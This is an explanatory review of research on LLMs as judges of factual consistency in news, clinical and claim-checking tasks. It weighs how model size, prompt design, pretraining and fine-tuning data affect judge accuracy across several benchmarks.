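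Many of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, because with this many summaries in each class, a judge guessing at random would often score up to 2 points above or below 50%. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single gain, but it does not hold under every prompt or on both news collections. With few-shot prompts, Llama 2-Chat fell from 50.3% to 44.5% between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Orca 2 fell from 51.6% to 46.4%. On XSum with the zero-shot prompt, the larger Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 models scored below the smaller ones. Later researchers have tested more capable models at more sizes.

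### Prompts

Each prompt comparison uses the same model, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Chain of thought raised GPT-4's zero-shot score from 72.0% to 74.9% and lowered ChatGPT's from 69.0% to 66.6%. Among the open models, only the two Orca 2 models improved with it. *Orca 2* (2023) reports that Microsoft trained them on several ways of solving a problem, including step-by-step reasoning. Scores fell by up to 1.7 points for Llama 2-Chat and up to 3.7 points for Vicuna 1.5.

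GPT-4's gain also depends on the mix of articles. With chain of thought, its balanced accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.3% on CNN/DailyMail but fell from 69.8% to 67.3% on XSum. More than two-thirds of the test set comes from CNN/DailyMail. If the two collections had equal weight, the overall gain would be 1.4 points instead of 2.9.

Adding examples to the plain prompt lowered the scores of seven of the nine models tested with both versions and raised those of ChatGPT and the smaller Orca 2. Luo and colleagues suggest that the open models had seen few instructions this long in training, or that two examples cannot represent the range of possible errors. Longer prompts also push more articles past a model's input limit, which would lower the score automatically. The limit cannot explain the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat's drop to 44.5%, because the 7-billion-parameter model has the same limit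 and scored 50.3% on the same inputs.

The researchers called the effect of prompts inconclusive. They used one wording of each prompt and one pair of examples for each collection, so their results are weak evidence about other wordings or examples. Tang, Goyal and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's scores varied substantially with the prompt. They measured 62.7% on recent XSum summaries with a different zero-shot prompt, compared with 69.0% in the later study. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two tests.

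### Pretraining data

Luo and colleagues examined pretraining by comparing models built on Llama with models built on Llama 2. Vicuna suits this comparison because the researchers describe the fine-tuning data as the same for version 1.3, built on Llama, and version 1.5, built on Llama 2. FastChat, the project that released both versions, gives the amount as 370 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base models of Llama and Llama 2 on one dataset, DocNLI.

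| Comparison | Built on Llama | Built on Llama 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, zero-shot | 48.2 | 53.3 | +5.1 |
| Vicuna 13B, zero-shot | 48.4 | 55.4 | +7.0 |
| Vicuna 7B, zero-shot CoT | 47.7 | 49.6 | +1.9 |
| Vicuna 13B, zero-shot CoT | 48.2 | 54.1 | +5.9 |
| 7B base model fine-tuned on DocNLI | 56.0 | 60.3 | +4.3 |

They concluded that more pretraining data makes a better judge, and that the effect may grow with model size. These comparisons hold size, prompt and fine-tuning data fixed, but the pretraining data differs in more than quantity. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta also changed the mix of sources, cleaned the data more thoroughly and gave more weight to the most factual sources. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the corpus grew from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens, a larger increase than the 0.4 trillion that Luo and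 colleagues cite.

Meta also doubled the amount of text the model can take in, from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,000. This affects the comparison directly because over-long inputs counted as wrong. If a judge guesses at random and a share u of each class is too long for it, its expected balanced accuracy is

50% × (1 − u)

Scores below 50%, such as those of Vicuna 1.3, would be unsurprising under this rule. For the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna with the zero-shot prompt, the input limit alone could produce the 7-point gap if about one article in eight was too long for the older version. The researchers do not report how many articles were too long. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that Llama 2 was a better starting point than Llama for this task, but it does not show that the additional pretraining text was the reason.

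### Fine-tuning data

Vicuna 1.5, Llama 2-Chat and Orca 2 all start from Llama 2, so comparing models of the same size keeps the pretraining fixed. With the zero-shot prompt, Vicuna 1.5 led Llama 2-Chat by 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 3.2 at 13 billion. Orca 2 scored below Llama 2-Chat at both sizes with this prompt but above it with chain of thought, so the ranking depends on the prompt.

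Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat differ in training method as well as data. According to LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5* page, Vicuna was trained on about 125,000 conversations through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the whole fine-tuning stage, of which the data is only one part.

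Fine-tuning on DocNLI produced a much larger difference. DocNLI (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) contains 942,314 training pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Many of the negative examples are human-written summaries that a program altered by replacing words, names or a whole sentence. Luo and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the pairs once, with "yes" or "no" as the answer.

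| Judge | CNN/DailyMail, old systems | CNN/DailyMail, early Transformers | CNN/DailyMail, recent models | XSum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 51.2 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2 7B with DocNLI | 66.0 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 52.6 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 13B with DocNLI | 66.6 | 69.7 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 61.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DocNLI beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat by almost 6 points. The researchers concluded that well-chosen fine-tuning data is essential, and cheaper than more parameters or pretraining. But most of the gain was on CNN/DailyMail, and DocNLI includes articles from that collection. There was almost no gain on recent models' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Luo and colleagues point out that replacing words and names produces only some of the errors real summarisers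 make, which would explain why the training helped mainly with older systems' summaries.

The comparison also leaves out the untuned base model. The researchers trained that model on DocNLI but compared the result with Llama 2-Chat, so the gap of 9 to 10 points reflects both DocNLI and any effect of Meta's dialogue training. Even the 13-billion-parameter model trained on DocNLI scored below QAFactEval (65.9%), an older checker that generates questions and compares the answers in the summary with those in the document.

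### Clinical summaries

For the clinical test, Luo and colleagues created TreatFact. Four experts in evidence-based medicine chose 85 abstracts of studies on medical treatments. ChatGPT and a 13-billion Vicuna model each summarised all of them, which gave 170 summaries. The experts checked whether each summary correctly reported:

- the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes
- the direction of the result (positive, negative or no effect)
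- the strength of the claim, meaning how certain the conclusion was

They also gave an overall score from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as consistent. By this standard, 75 summaries were consistent and 95 were not.

The researchers tested only ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three older checkers on TreatFact, so their findings on size, pretraining data and fine-tuning data come only from news. Of the four factors, they varied only the prompt on clinical text, by adding the experts' checklist to the instruction. SummaC, in the table, compares a summary with the document sentence by sentence.

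| Judge | News | Clinical | Clinical, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 69.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 72.0 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| SummaC, zero-shot version | 61.6 | 47.2 | – |
| SummaC, trained version | 63.9 | 52.1 | – |
| QAFactEval | 65.9 | 51.4 | – |

Both GPT models labeled almost every summary consistent. GPT-4's scores are what a judge would get by flagging two of the 95 inconsistent summaries without the checklist, four with it, and no consistent summaries in either case. The checklist's apparent gain of 1.1 points thus amounts to about two summaries. Yes-or-no answers also don't show whether GPT-4 rated the inconsistent summaries as less likely to be consistent than the others. If it did, a stricter threshold might have caught more of them.

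Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to small wording changes that alter clinical meaning. For example, the models passed summaries that left out the current condition of the patients in the study. But the models were prompted to judge only whether the document supported the information in the summary, which could be interpreted as permitting omissions. In a news example, the researchers counted it as an error when GPT-4 flagged a summary for leaving out important information. The models may therefore have failed partly because their instructions differed from the experts' standard.

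The clinical labels are also uncertain. Two experts labelled 78 of the summaries, and their agreement on whether a summary deserved full marks was only 0.55. The researchers do not say whether they corrected this figure for chance. If it is the share of summaries on which the experts agreed, and both made random errors equally often, each was wrong about 34% of the time. A perfect judge would then match one expert's labels on 66% of the summaries. Such noise would limit the scores but would not explain why the GPT models flagged so few summaries.

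The drop from news to clinical text could have causes other than subject matter. TreatFact also has a stricter labelling rule and different summarisers, since AggreFact contains no summaries by ChatGPT-style models. In addition, the older checkers kept decision thresholds chosen on news. A fairer test would have the same models summarise both kinds of document and the same experts label the summaries by one rule.

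Later researchers have studied all four factors again with newer models, usually one or two at a time. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) and *MedVAL-Bench* both test automated evaluators of medical text against physicians' judgements.

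## Do larger models detect more inconsistencies?

Luo and colleagues found that larger models did slightly better, but their open models could barely do the task. Other researchers have made more comparisons between models of the same family and generation that differ mainly in their number of parameters. Models of about 7 billion parameters often do much better than very small ones. Above that size, some larger models are better judges, many are no better, and in one test accuracy fell as model size increased across a whole family.

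There is good reason to expect larger models to be better judges. Suppose an article says early on that a charity employs 40 people, and near the end that it will hire 10 more. A summary says that the charity's workforce will grow by a quarter. To confirm this, a judge has to link two distant sentences, recognise "workforce" as a paraphrase and work out that 10 is a quarter of 40. Larger models tend to be better at all three tasks.

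The benefit of model size might also run out. If most errors in a test are obvious, a small model already catches them. Wrong labels limit measured scores. Larger models also know more about the world, so they may accept a detail because it is true, even though the source never mentions it.

### Early ladders

The first large comparison did not ask models for verdicts at all. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, built a benchmark called FIB, which pairs a consistent and an inconsistent summary of the same news article. They calculated a score for each summary from the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. The model got a pair right if the consistent summary scored higher, so guessing would give 50%. For a document d and a summary of T tokens s₁ to s_T, the score is:

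Score = (1/T) Σ log P(sₜ | d, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) − (1/T) Σ log P(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

This measures how much the document raises the probability of the summary. The subtraction removes the advantage of summaries that are likely regardless of the document, and dividing by T keeps summaries from scoring higher just because they are short.

Tam and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. The table gives results for five families on the 3,124 pairs from XSum.

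| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Trained on XSum and CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 69.7% (1.3B) | 75.1% (175B) | No |
| BLOOM | 68.8% (1.1B) | 72.4% (176B) | No |
| T5-LM-Adapt | 68.7% (3B) | 69.8% (11B) | No |
| FLAN-T5 | 59.9% (3B) | 63.7% (11B) | Yes |
| T0 | 57.6% (3B) | 46.6% (11B) | Yes |

OPT gained 5.4 points from a 130-fold increase in size. BLOOM reached 72.6% at 3 billion parameters and did no better at 176 billion. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, had the highest score, 75.4%.

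The results for T0 and FLAN-T5 are weak evidence about size, because their developers had trained them on the two news collections that supplied the test's articles and summaries. Many of the reference summaries in XSum contain details missing from the article, and Tam and colleagues had to edit about 90% of those they used. They suggest that training on such summaries explains the low scores. Another of their tests supports this explanation. When given an edited summary and its inconsistent original, OPT-175B preferred the edited version 84% of the time, the smaller T0 53% and the larger T0 30%. The larger T0 may have learned the faults of its training data more thoroughly than the smaller one.

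The scoring method also mattered far more than model size. Without the subtraction, OPT-175B's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.4%. Even with it, models strongly favoured copied text. When the inconsistent summary was made of sentences copied from a CNN/DailyMail article, BLOOM preferred the consistent one only 9.6% of the time. FIB therefore measures something related to judging, but a model's preference between two summaries is not the same as its judgement of whether a single summary is consistent.

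Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, developed a more elaborate score of this kind, FFLM. It combines three quantities:

- how much the document raises the probability of the summary
- how much the summary raises the probability of the document
- how much more probable the summary becomes when the model has already seen a copy of it, which should be little if the document supports it

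Jia and colleagues calculated FFLM with Llama models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and compared the scores with human ratings on five datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people better than the 3-billion one on every dataset, but the 13-billion one did not consistently improve on it. They suggest that larger models memorise more biases from their pretraining text, but did not test this. The 3-billion model also came from OpenLLaMA, a separate project that reproduced Llama with other data, so the gain from 3 to 7 billion parameters could reflect the different pretraining data rather than size.

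The same experiments show why prompted judges may need more parameters. When Jia and colleagues prompted the 7-billion-parameter Llama for a rating, its answers had almost no correlation with human ratings on one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries (−0.01). FFLM, which uses the same model's probabilities, reached 0.62. The probabilities contained useful information that the model failed to express in its answers. Comparing prompted judges of different sizes therefore partly measures how well each model follows instructions.

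### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes for prompted judges. It tests seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on FHSumBench, a benchmark built by the same team.

The benchmark uses news summaries that people had labelled correct, or from which the marked errors could be removed. A program found the names in each summary and added a short description from the database Wikidata to one of them. One summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. Adding "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast" produces a factual hallucination, which is true but absent from the article, while adding "a city in America" produces a non-factual hallucination, which is both false and absent. The benchmark has 501 summaries with factual hallucinations,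 410 with non-factual ones and 425 without an addition.

The judge answers yes or no to whether the article supports the summary and whether the summary is true, and the two answers together place the summary in one of the three classes. FHSumBench thus tests judgement of both faithfulness to the source and facts about the world, and a judge can notice an addition but still choose the wrong class.

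The table shows the share of each class that the judges classified correctly with a plain zero-shot prompt. The last column averages the three shares, and random guessing would score 33%. This average replaces the overall scores that Qi and colleagues report, because they averaged recall over four classes for most models but over three for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | Factual hallucination | Non-factual hallucination | No hallucination | Average |
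|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.1 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.2 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | 91.2 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.9 | 79.0 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.0 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.4 | 94.2 | 76.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 94.9 | 50.6 | 62.0 |

The average rose by 37 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, although the 3-billion-parameter model was an exception because it labelled almost every summary false. The average barely changed between 7 and 72 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model did best, and also beat the 72-billion one when the prompt included examples or asked for a chain of thought. Its lead of about 3 points is somewhat more than chance would usually produce with this many summaries. The 7-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o.

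The average is flat because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The 32-billion-parameter model passed 82% of the clean summaries, compared with 63% for the 7-billion one, but correctly classified only 19% of the factual hallucinations, compared with 34%. In Qi and colleagues' full results, the larger model did worse on factual hallucinations both with this prompt and with the retrieval method they discuss, although they write that it did better.

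They examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors to find out why factual hallucinations are so hard to classify. GPT-4o had written a chain of thought before each verdict, which lowered its accuracy on this class from 41% to 22%. In 19 of the 30 cases it found no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the addition as supported by the article. In nine it called the addition false for lack of evidence. In the other two it made reasoning errors, such as identifying the problem but ignoring it in the verdict.

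One summary describes Scotland as the "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article does not mention. GPT-4o flagged the phrase as factual but irrelevant and judged the summary faithful. Some human readers would agree, because they would consider the location of Scotland common knowledge. But the prompt's criterion was whether the article implied the information, so the verdict was wrong. GPT-4o had found the added information but applied the wrong rule to it, and extra parameters may do little to correct that kind of mistake.

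Qi and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge. In their reflection retrieval method, the judge first looks for evidence in the article, then decides what is missing and searches for it in a knowledge base whose descriptions GPT-4o wrote. The method corrected 11 of the 19 cases in which GPT-4o had found no hallucination. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised accuracy on factual hallucinations from 18% to 48% but lowered accuracy on clean summaries from 76% to 52%. With retrieval, this model scored slightly higher than the 32-billion-parameter one (60.1% against 59.0%), so the ranking of the two largest models depends on the method.

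### Do smaller judges gain more from better prompts?

Qi and colleagues concluded that solved examples help smaller models most. Adding three examples raised Llama3-8B's average from 39.7% to 48.0% but lowered GPT-4o's by about 1 point and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's by 2.

The Qwen results suggest that whether examples help depends more on a judge's initial accuracy than on its size. Examples raised the averages of the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models by 4 and 5 points and lowered those of the other five. The 7-billion-parameter model lost almost 5 points, although Llama3-8B, which is about as large, gained. All three judges that gained had started at 40% or below, and all those that lost had started above 46%. Examples may mainly help a judge that has not understood the task.

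Asking for a chain of thought lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 7 points and changed the three larger models' averages by about 1 point or less. The published results for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models with this prompt are identical to the last digit, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake.

### Tests in which larger judges did no better

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested judges inside a method called conformal filtering, which removes doubtful claims from an answer:

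1. A model splits each answer into single claims, and the judge scores how well a reference text supports each one.
2. For each answer in a labelled calibration set, the method finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim.
3. It then chooses one cut-off that is high enough for a target share of those answers, such as 90%.
4. In new answers, it keeps only the claims that score above this cut-off.

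If the new answers resemble the calibration set, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim, whichever judge supplied the scores. A better judge lets the method keep more true claims.

In the main test, judges checked short biographies against each person's Wikipedia page. Among Llama judges with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, larger ones kept more true claims. SmolLM2 judges, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, showed no clear trend, and Qwen3 judges got worse as size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion. A second test, which also covered mathematics and search questions, included only answers that had contained enough correct information before filtering. The smallest Qwen3 judge preserved that information about as often as the largest.

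The larger Qwen3 models were not necessarily less accurate judges, because the cut-off depends on the highest score given to a false claim in each answer. If a judge gives the maximum score to a false claim in 11% of the answers, the method must set the cut-off at the maximum to meet the 90% target, which removes every claim. A larger judge could therefore be right more often overall but keep fewer true claims because of a few overconfident scores. Chen and colleagues do not report whether this happened with Qwen3.

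They also compared these judges with much smaller models trained for natural language inference. A 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, fine-tuned on DocNLI, matched or beat the LLM judges on the biographies. They estimate that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, uses about 29 times as much computation as DeBERTa to process the same 2,000 tokens.

gpt-oss-20b in turn kept more true claims than Qwen3-8B, which shows that "larger" can be ambiguous. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 21 billion parameters in total but uses 3.6 billion at a time, while Qwen3-8B uses all 8.2 billion.

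In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about size with a different test. They took 100 questions with long reference answers and produced five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its details changed. In one example, the date given for the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, and then to 1781. A good judge should give each version a lower score than the one before. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line as errors accumulate, and Kendall's tau measures how well they preserve the order. A perfect judge would get 1 on both, ignoring the minus sign.

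| Judge | Parameters | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Prometheus 2 | 7B | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Gharsallah and colleagues concluded that larger models do not necessarily judge better. Phi-4 beat the larger Mistral model and tied with Llama on Pearson correlation, but Llama had the best tau. The judges also come from several developers, so they differ in training as well as size.

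Changing the method made more difference than changing the judge in any way. The researchers had an LLM split each answer into claims and a separate small model compare the claims with the reference. This method gave a tau of 0.96 with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.94 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The LLM's size could have little effect because the LLM only split the answers.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, also report that hallucination detection does not improve steadily with model size, but the size is that of the models that wrote the text. They used a fixed set of metrics, including GPT-4 as a judge, to score text by 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, so the results are not evidence about larger judges.

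### Newer models

Comparisons from November 2026 also give mixed results. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges the same evidence for 293 claims from three datasets. Of three Qwen models, the largest, with 122 billion parameters, was the best on FEVER and the worst on AVeriTeC, both standard sets of claims for fact-checking. Differences on so few claims may be due to chance. Larger models did not abstain less either. Among claims with a definite label, the 9-billion-parameter model abstained on the fewest.

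Larger judges may also share errors that adding parameters does not remove. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measures how much two judges' errors fall on the same claims, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from their accuracies alone and 1 is complete overlap. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge and a large Gemma judge scored 0.78, while the same Qwen judge and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 0.52. The larger Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Similar training, misleading evidence or faulty labels could produce this pattern.

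The clearest gain from a larger model is in a related task, judging how faithfully drawings match their descriptions. *SVGFaith* (2026) compared two Qwen3.5 judges on this task using the same five-point scale. The 122-billion-parameter model chose the better of two drawings 10 to 13 percentage points more often than the 9-billion-parameter model, depending on the test. The larger model uses only about 10 billion parameters at a time, so the two need similar computation per token.

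Most of this gain came from having fewer ties, which count as errors. On pairs from an arena, the smaller judge gave both drawings the same score 27% of the time and the larger judge 18%. When they did not tie, the smaller judge was right about 90% of the time and the larger judge about 92%. In the other two tests, both were right about 98% or 99% of the time when they did not tie. Giving the smaller judge a ten-point scale recovered about half of the arena gain.

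### Why the results disagree

The benefit of size depends partly on how much room a test leaves for improvement. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge scored below chance on FHSumBench, so larger ones could improve a lot. The filtering tests left less room because each judge checked one short claim at a time against a relevant page, which DeBERTa could already do well. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B scored 11 points above Llama 3.1 8B on Seo and colleagues' corrected benchmark, which includes claims that combine facts from several documents. Those two models come from different releases, so size may not explain the whole gap.

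FHSumBench also barely tests the skills that size should improve. Its errors are short descriptions added after a name, so finding them requires no arithmetic and rarely requires connecting distant sentences. None of these studies separates claims that require such steps from claims that don't. Testing models of increasing size on both kinds of claim would show whether size stops helping in general or only on easy errors.

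There is only weak evidence that the best current judges have little room to improve. Feng and colleagues describe binary factual consistency as largely saturated for frontier judges, because four of the five they compared had almost the same agreement with human labels (0.77 to 0.79 after correction for chance). But the fifth, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 0.88, so the other four still had room to improve.

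The choice of metric explains some of the remaining disagreement. Accuracy depends on the threshold a judge uses, a correlation depends on the order of its scores, and conformal filtering depends on its worst overconfident mistakes, so a larger model can improve on one of these and not on another. Its verdicts can also become more stable without becoming more accurate. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how stable factuality verdicts are under rewording, and the result rose from 0.85 for Qwen3 8B to 0.95 for Qwen3 32B.

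Accuracy often differs more between model families than between sizes within a family. On FHSumBench, Qwen2.5 7B scored 23 points above Llama3-8B with the same prompt, while no larger Qwen2.5 model beat the 7B by more than about 3 points. Given the same instructions and claims in the filtering test, Llama judges improved with size but Qwen3 judges did not. A developer with a judge of about 7 billion parameters should therefore try other models of that size before paying for a larger one from the same family.

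## Which prompt designs make an evaluator more accurate?

Changing the prompt takes less work than changing the model. Suppose a document says that a museum reopened in May after closing for eight months, and that residents enter free on Sundays. The claim to check is "The museum, which closed for eight months, is free on Sundays." The right verdict is "inconsistent", because only residents enter free. The table shows six ways to ask a judge about this claim.

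| Form | What the prompt asks for | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | "Does the document support every part of the claim? Answer yes or no." | None (the baseline) |
| Solved examples | The same question, after several other documents and claims with correct verdicts | An unclear criterion, such as how much inference to allow |
| Reasoning before the verdict | "Compare each part of the claim with the document step by step, then answer yes or no." | Hasty verdicts on claims that take several steps to check |
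| Verdict before the evidence | "Answer yes or no, then quote the passage that decides it." | Verdicts that nobody can audit, and reasoning that drifts to a wrong conclusion |
| Sentence by sentence | The same question about each sentence of a longer text | Errors that a judge overlooks in a long text |
| Single facts | Two questions: did the museum close for eight months, and is it free on Sundays? | Claims that are only partly supported |

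A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so reasoning must come before the verdict to influence it rather than only justify it. Checking sentences or single facts separately also requires a rule for combining the answers, usually that the whole text passes only if every part does.

### Comparisons from 2023

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) made a broad early comparison of prompts. They tested 17 LLMs on 150 pairs of a news article and a summary sentence. The sentence was correct in 25 pairs and contained one planted error in each of the other 125: a changed date, name, number or pronoun, or an added negation. They used five groups of prompts: zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, prompts that asked for the verdict before the evidence, and prompts that gave the model the persona of a journalist checking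 facts before publication. Each score is an average over the prompts in a group. Twelve of the models could take all five kinds of prompt.

The researchers' published scores contradict their conclusions that asking for the verdict first beat chain of thought in 8 of 12 cases and that the persona helped only GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives balanced accuracy for the six models with the best zero-shot scores.

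| Judge | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Persona | Chain of thought | Verdict, then evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 66.3 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.3 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| DaVinci-003 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| PaLM2-Bison | 82.3 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Bard | 79.3 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 82.0 | 71.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 | 77.2 |

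Chain-of-thought prompts scored higher than verdict-first prompts for 10 of the 12 models. The persona lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 9 points and helped only four models, all with zero-shot scores close to chance. The text may describe an earlier set of results than the table. Even the table is weak evidence for small differences, because there are only 25 correct sentences, and each one that a judge wrongly flags lowers balanced accuracy on that prompt by 2 points.

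Laban and colleagues also read more than 3,600 explanations that the models gave for flagging a sentence. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard explained the error correctly more than half the time. One sentence had been altered to call the television presenter Mary Berry "he". Alpaca-13B flagged the sentence but gave the false explanation that the article never mentioned Berry's announcement. Asking for an explanation therefore helps a human reviewer only if the model can identify the real error.

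Chain of thought looked more promising in another early test. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT summaries from six datasets and asked for a yes-or-no answer, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised balanced accuracy on five datasets by 1.7 to 11 points (from 76.5% to 83.3% on SummEval, for example) and lowered it by 1.6 points on XSumFaith. In their 2024 study of all four factors, the same researchers found that chain of thought lowered ChatGPT's score on a different collection. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, reports no difference in performance when models explained themselves before answering.

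One reason for the disagreement may be that models did not always reason first when the prompt told them to. Luo and colleagues found that ChatGPT quite often stated its conclusion first and then gave reasons for it. For example, it began one answer by declaring a summary consistent with its article. The article said that Italy's lower house had approved a bill, and the summary said that the prime minister had won the latest stage of a vote. When a study compares a prompt that asks for reasoning first with one that doesn't, the model may therefore sometimes be answering before it reasons under both prompts.

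The same experiments also had ChatGPT choose between a correct sentence and a faulty one. In one case, an article said that people on welfare payments provided half of a rental company's income, but a summary left out "half of". ChatGPT accepted this summary when judging it alone. When it saw the faulty sentence beside a correct one, it chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. It chose correctly in 85.2% of 373 such pairs. A developer can use this design to choose between two drafts, but not to check a single answer.

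### Nine solved examples

In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's few-shot performance was unstable, changing with the labels, order or number of examples. Seo and colleagues obtained much steadier gains when they gave 12 newer general-purpose LLMs the same nine examples and tested them on CLEARFACTS, their corrected benchmark.

The researchers used three examples for each of three labels: "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". They took the examples from ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, and from a synthetic set of claims that combine facts from several documents. Neither source overlapped with the test set. Each example included written reasoning that showed how to reach the verdict. Models such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o drafted this reasoning, and the researchers checked and refined it.

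For four of the models, the researchers repeated the test with four more sets of examples made in the same way. The table gives macro F1.

| Judge | Zero-shot | Nine examples | Range over four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 to 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 to 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 to 84.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | – |
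| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 to 75.1 |

With examples, o1 had the highest score of any model. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points from the examples, which brought it within a point of o1's score without them. Every alternative set of examples also beat the zero-shot prompt by at least 2.3 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due only to a lucky choice of nine examples. Examples made in another way might not work as well.

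The paper's introduction says that examples helped all but one of 12 models, but a later passage says they helped 12 of 13. The first count fits the experiment, because the thirteenth model, MiniCheck 7B, received no examples. The exception appears to be Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the appendix, its score on the claims from LLM-AggreFact, which make up most of the benchmark, falls from 88.1 to 86.2 with examples. Another table lists Qwen2.5 32B at 81.2 both with and without examples, but its scores with examples on each part of the benchmark are consistent with 83.9 overall.

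The few-shot prompt added examples and also changed the instruction. The zero-shot instruction told the judge to accept a statement that the document "strongly implied". The few-shot instruction told it to reject a statement if any information was missing from the document, and to mark each step of its reasoning as extraction, inference or conclusion. Judges became stricter with the few-shot prompt. On the ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues had set aside, o1's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 62%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stricter instruction. Testing that instruction without the examples would separate the two effects.

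Correcting the labels does not explain the gain from examples. The models that flagged labels for review had used the zero-shot prompt, so any bias from the correction should favour that prompt. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, examples helped more before the correction, when o1 gained 7.3 points, than after it, when o1 gained 5.5.

The benefit of solved examples also depended on the material. All 12 models improved on Hover's multi-document claims, which some of the examples resembled. On the tables and other complex material in CoverBench, seven models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. o1's score fell from 81.9 to 78.5, and o3-mini's from 84.1 to 80.6. Seo and colleagues suggest that a few examples cannot cover so many formats. A developer who checks claims against financial tables should therefore test examples on those tables before relying on the average gain.

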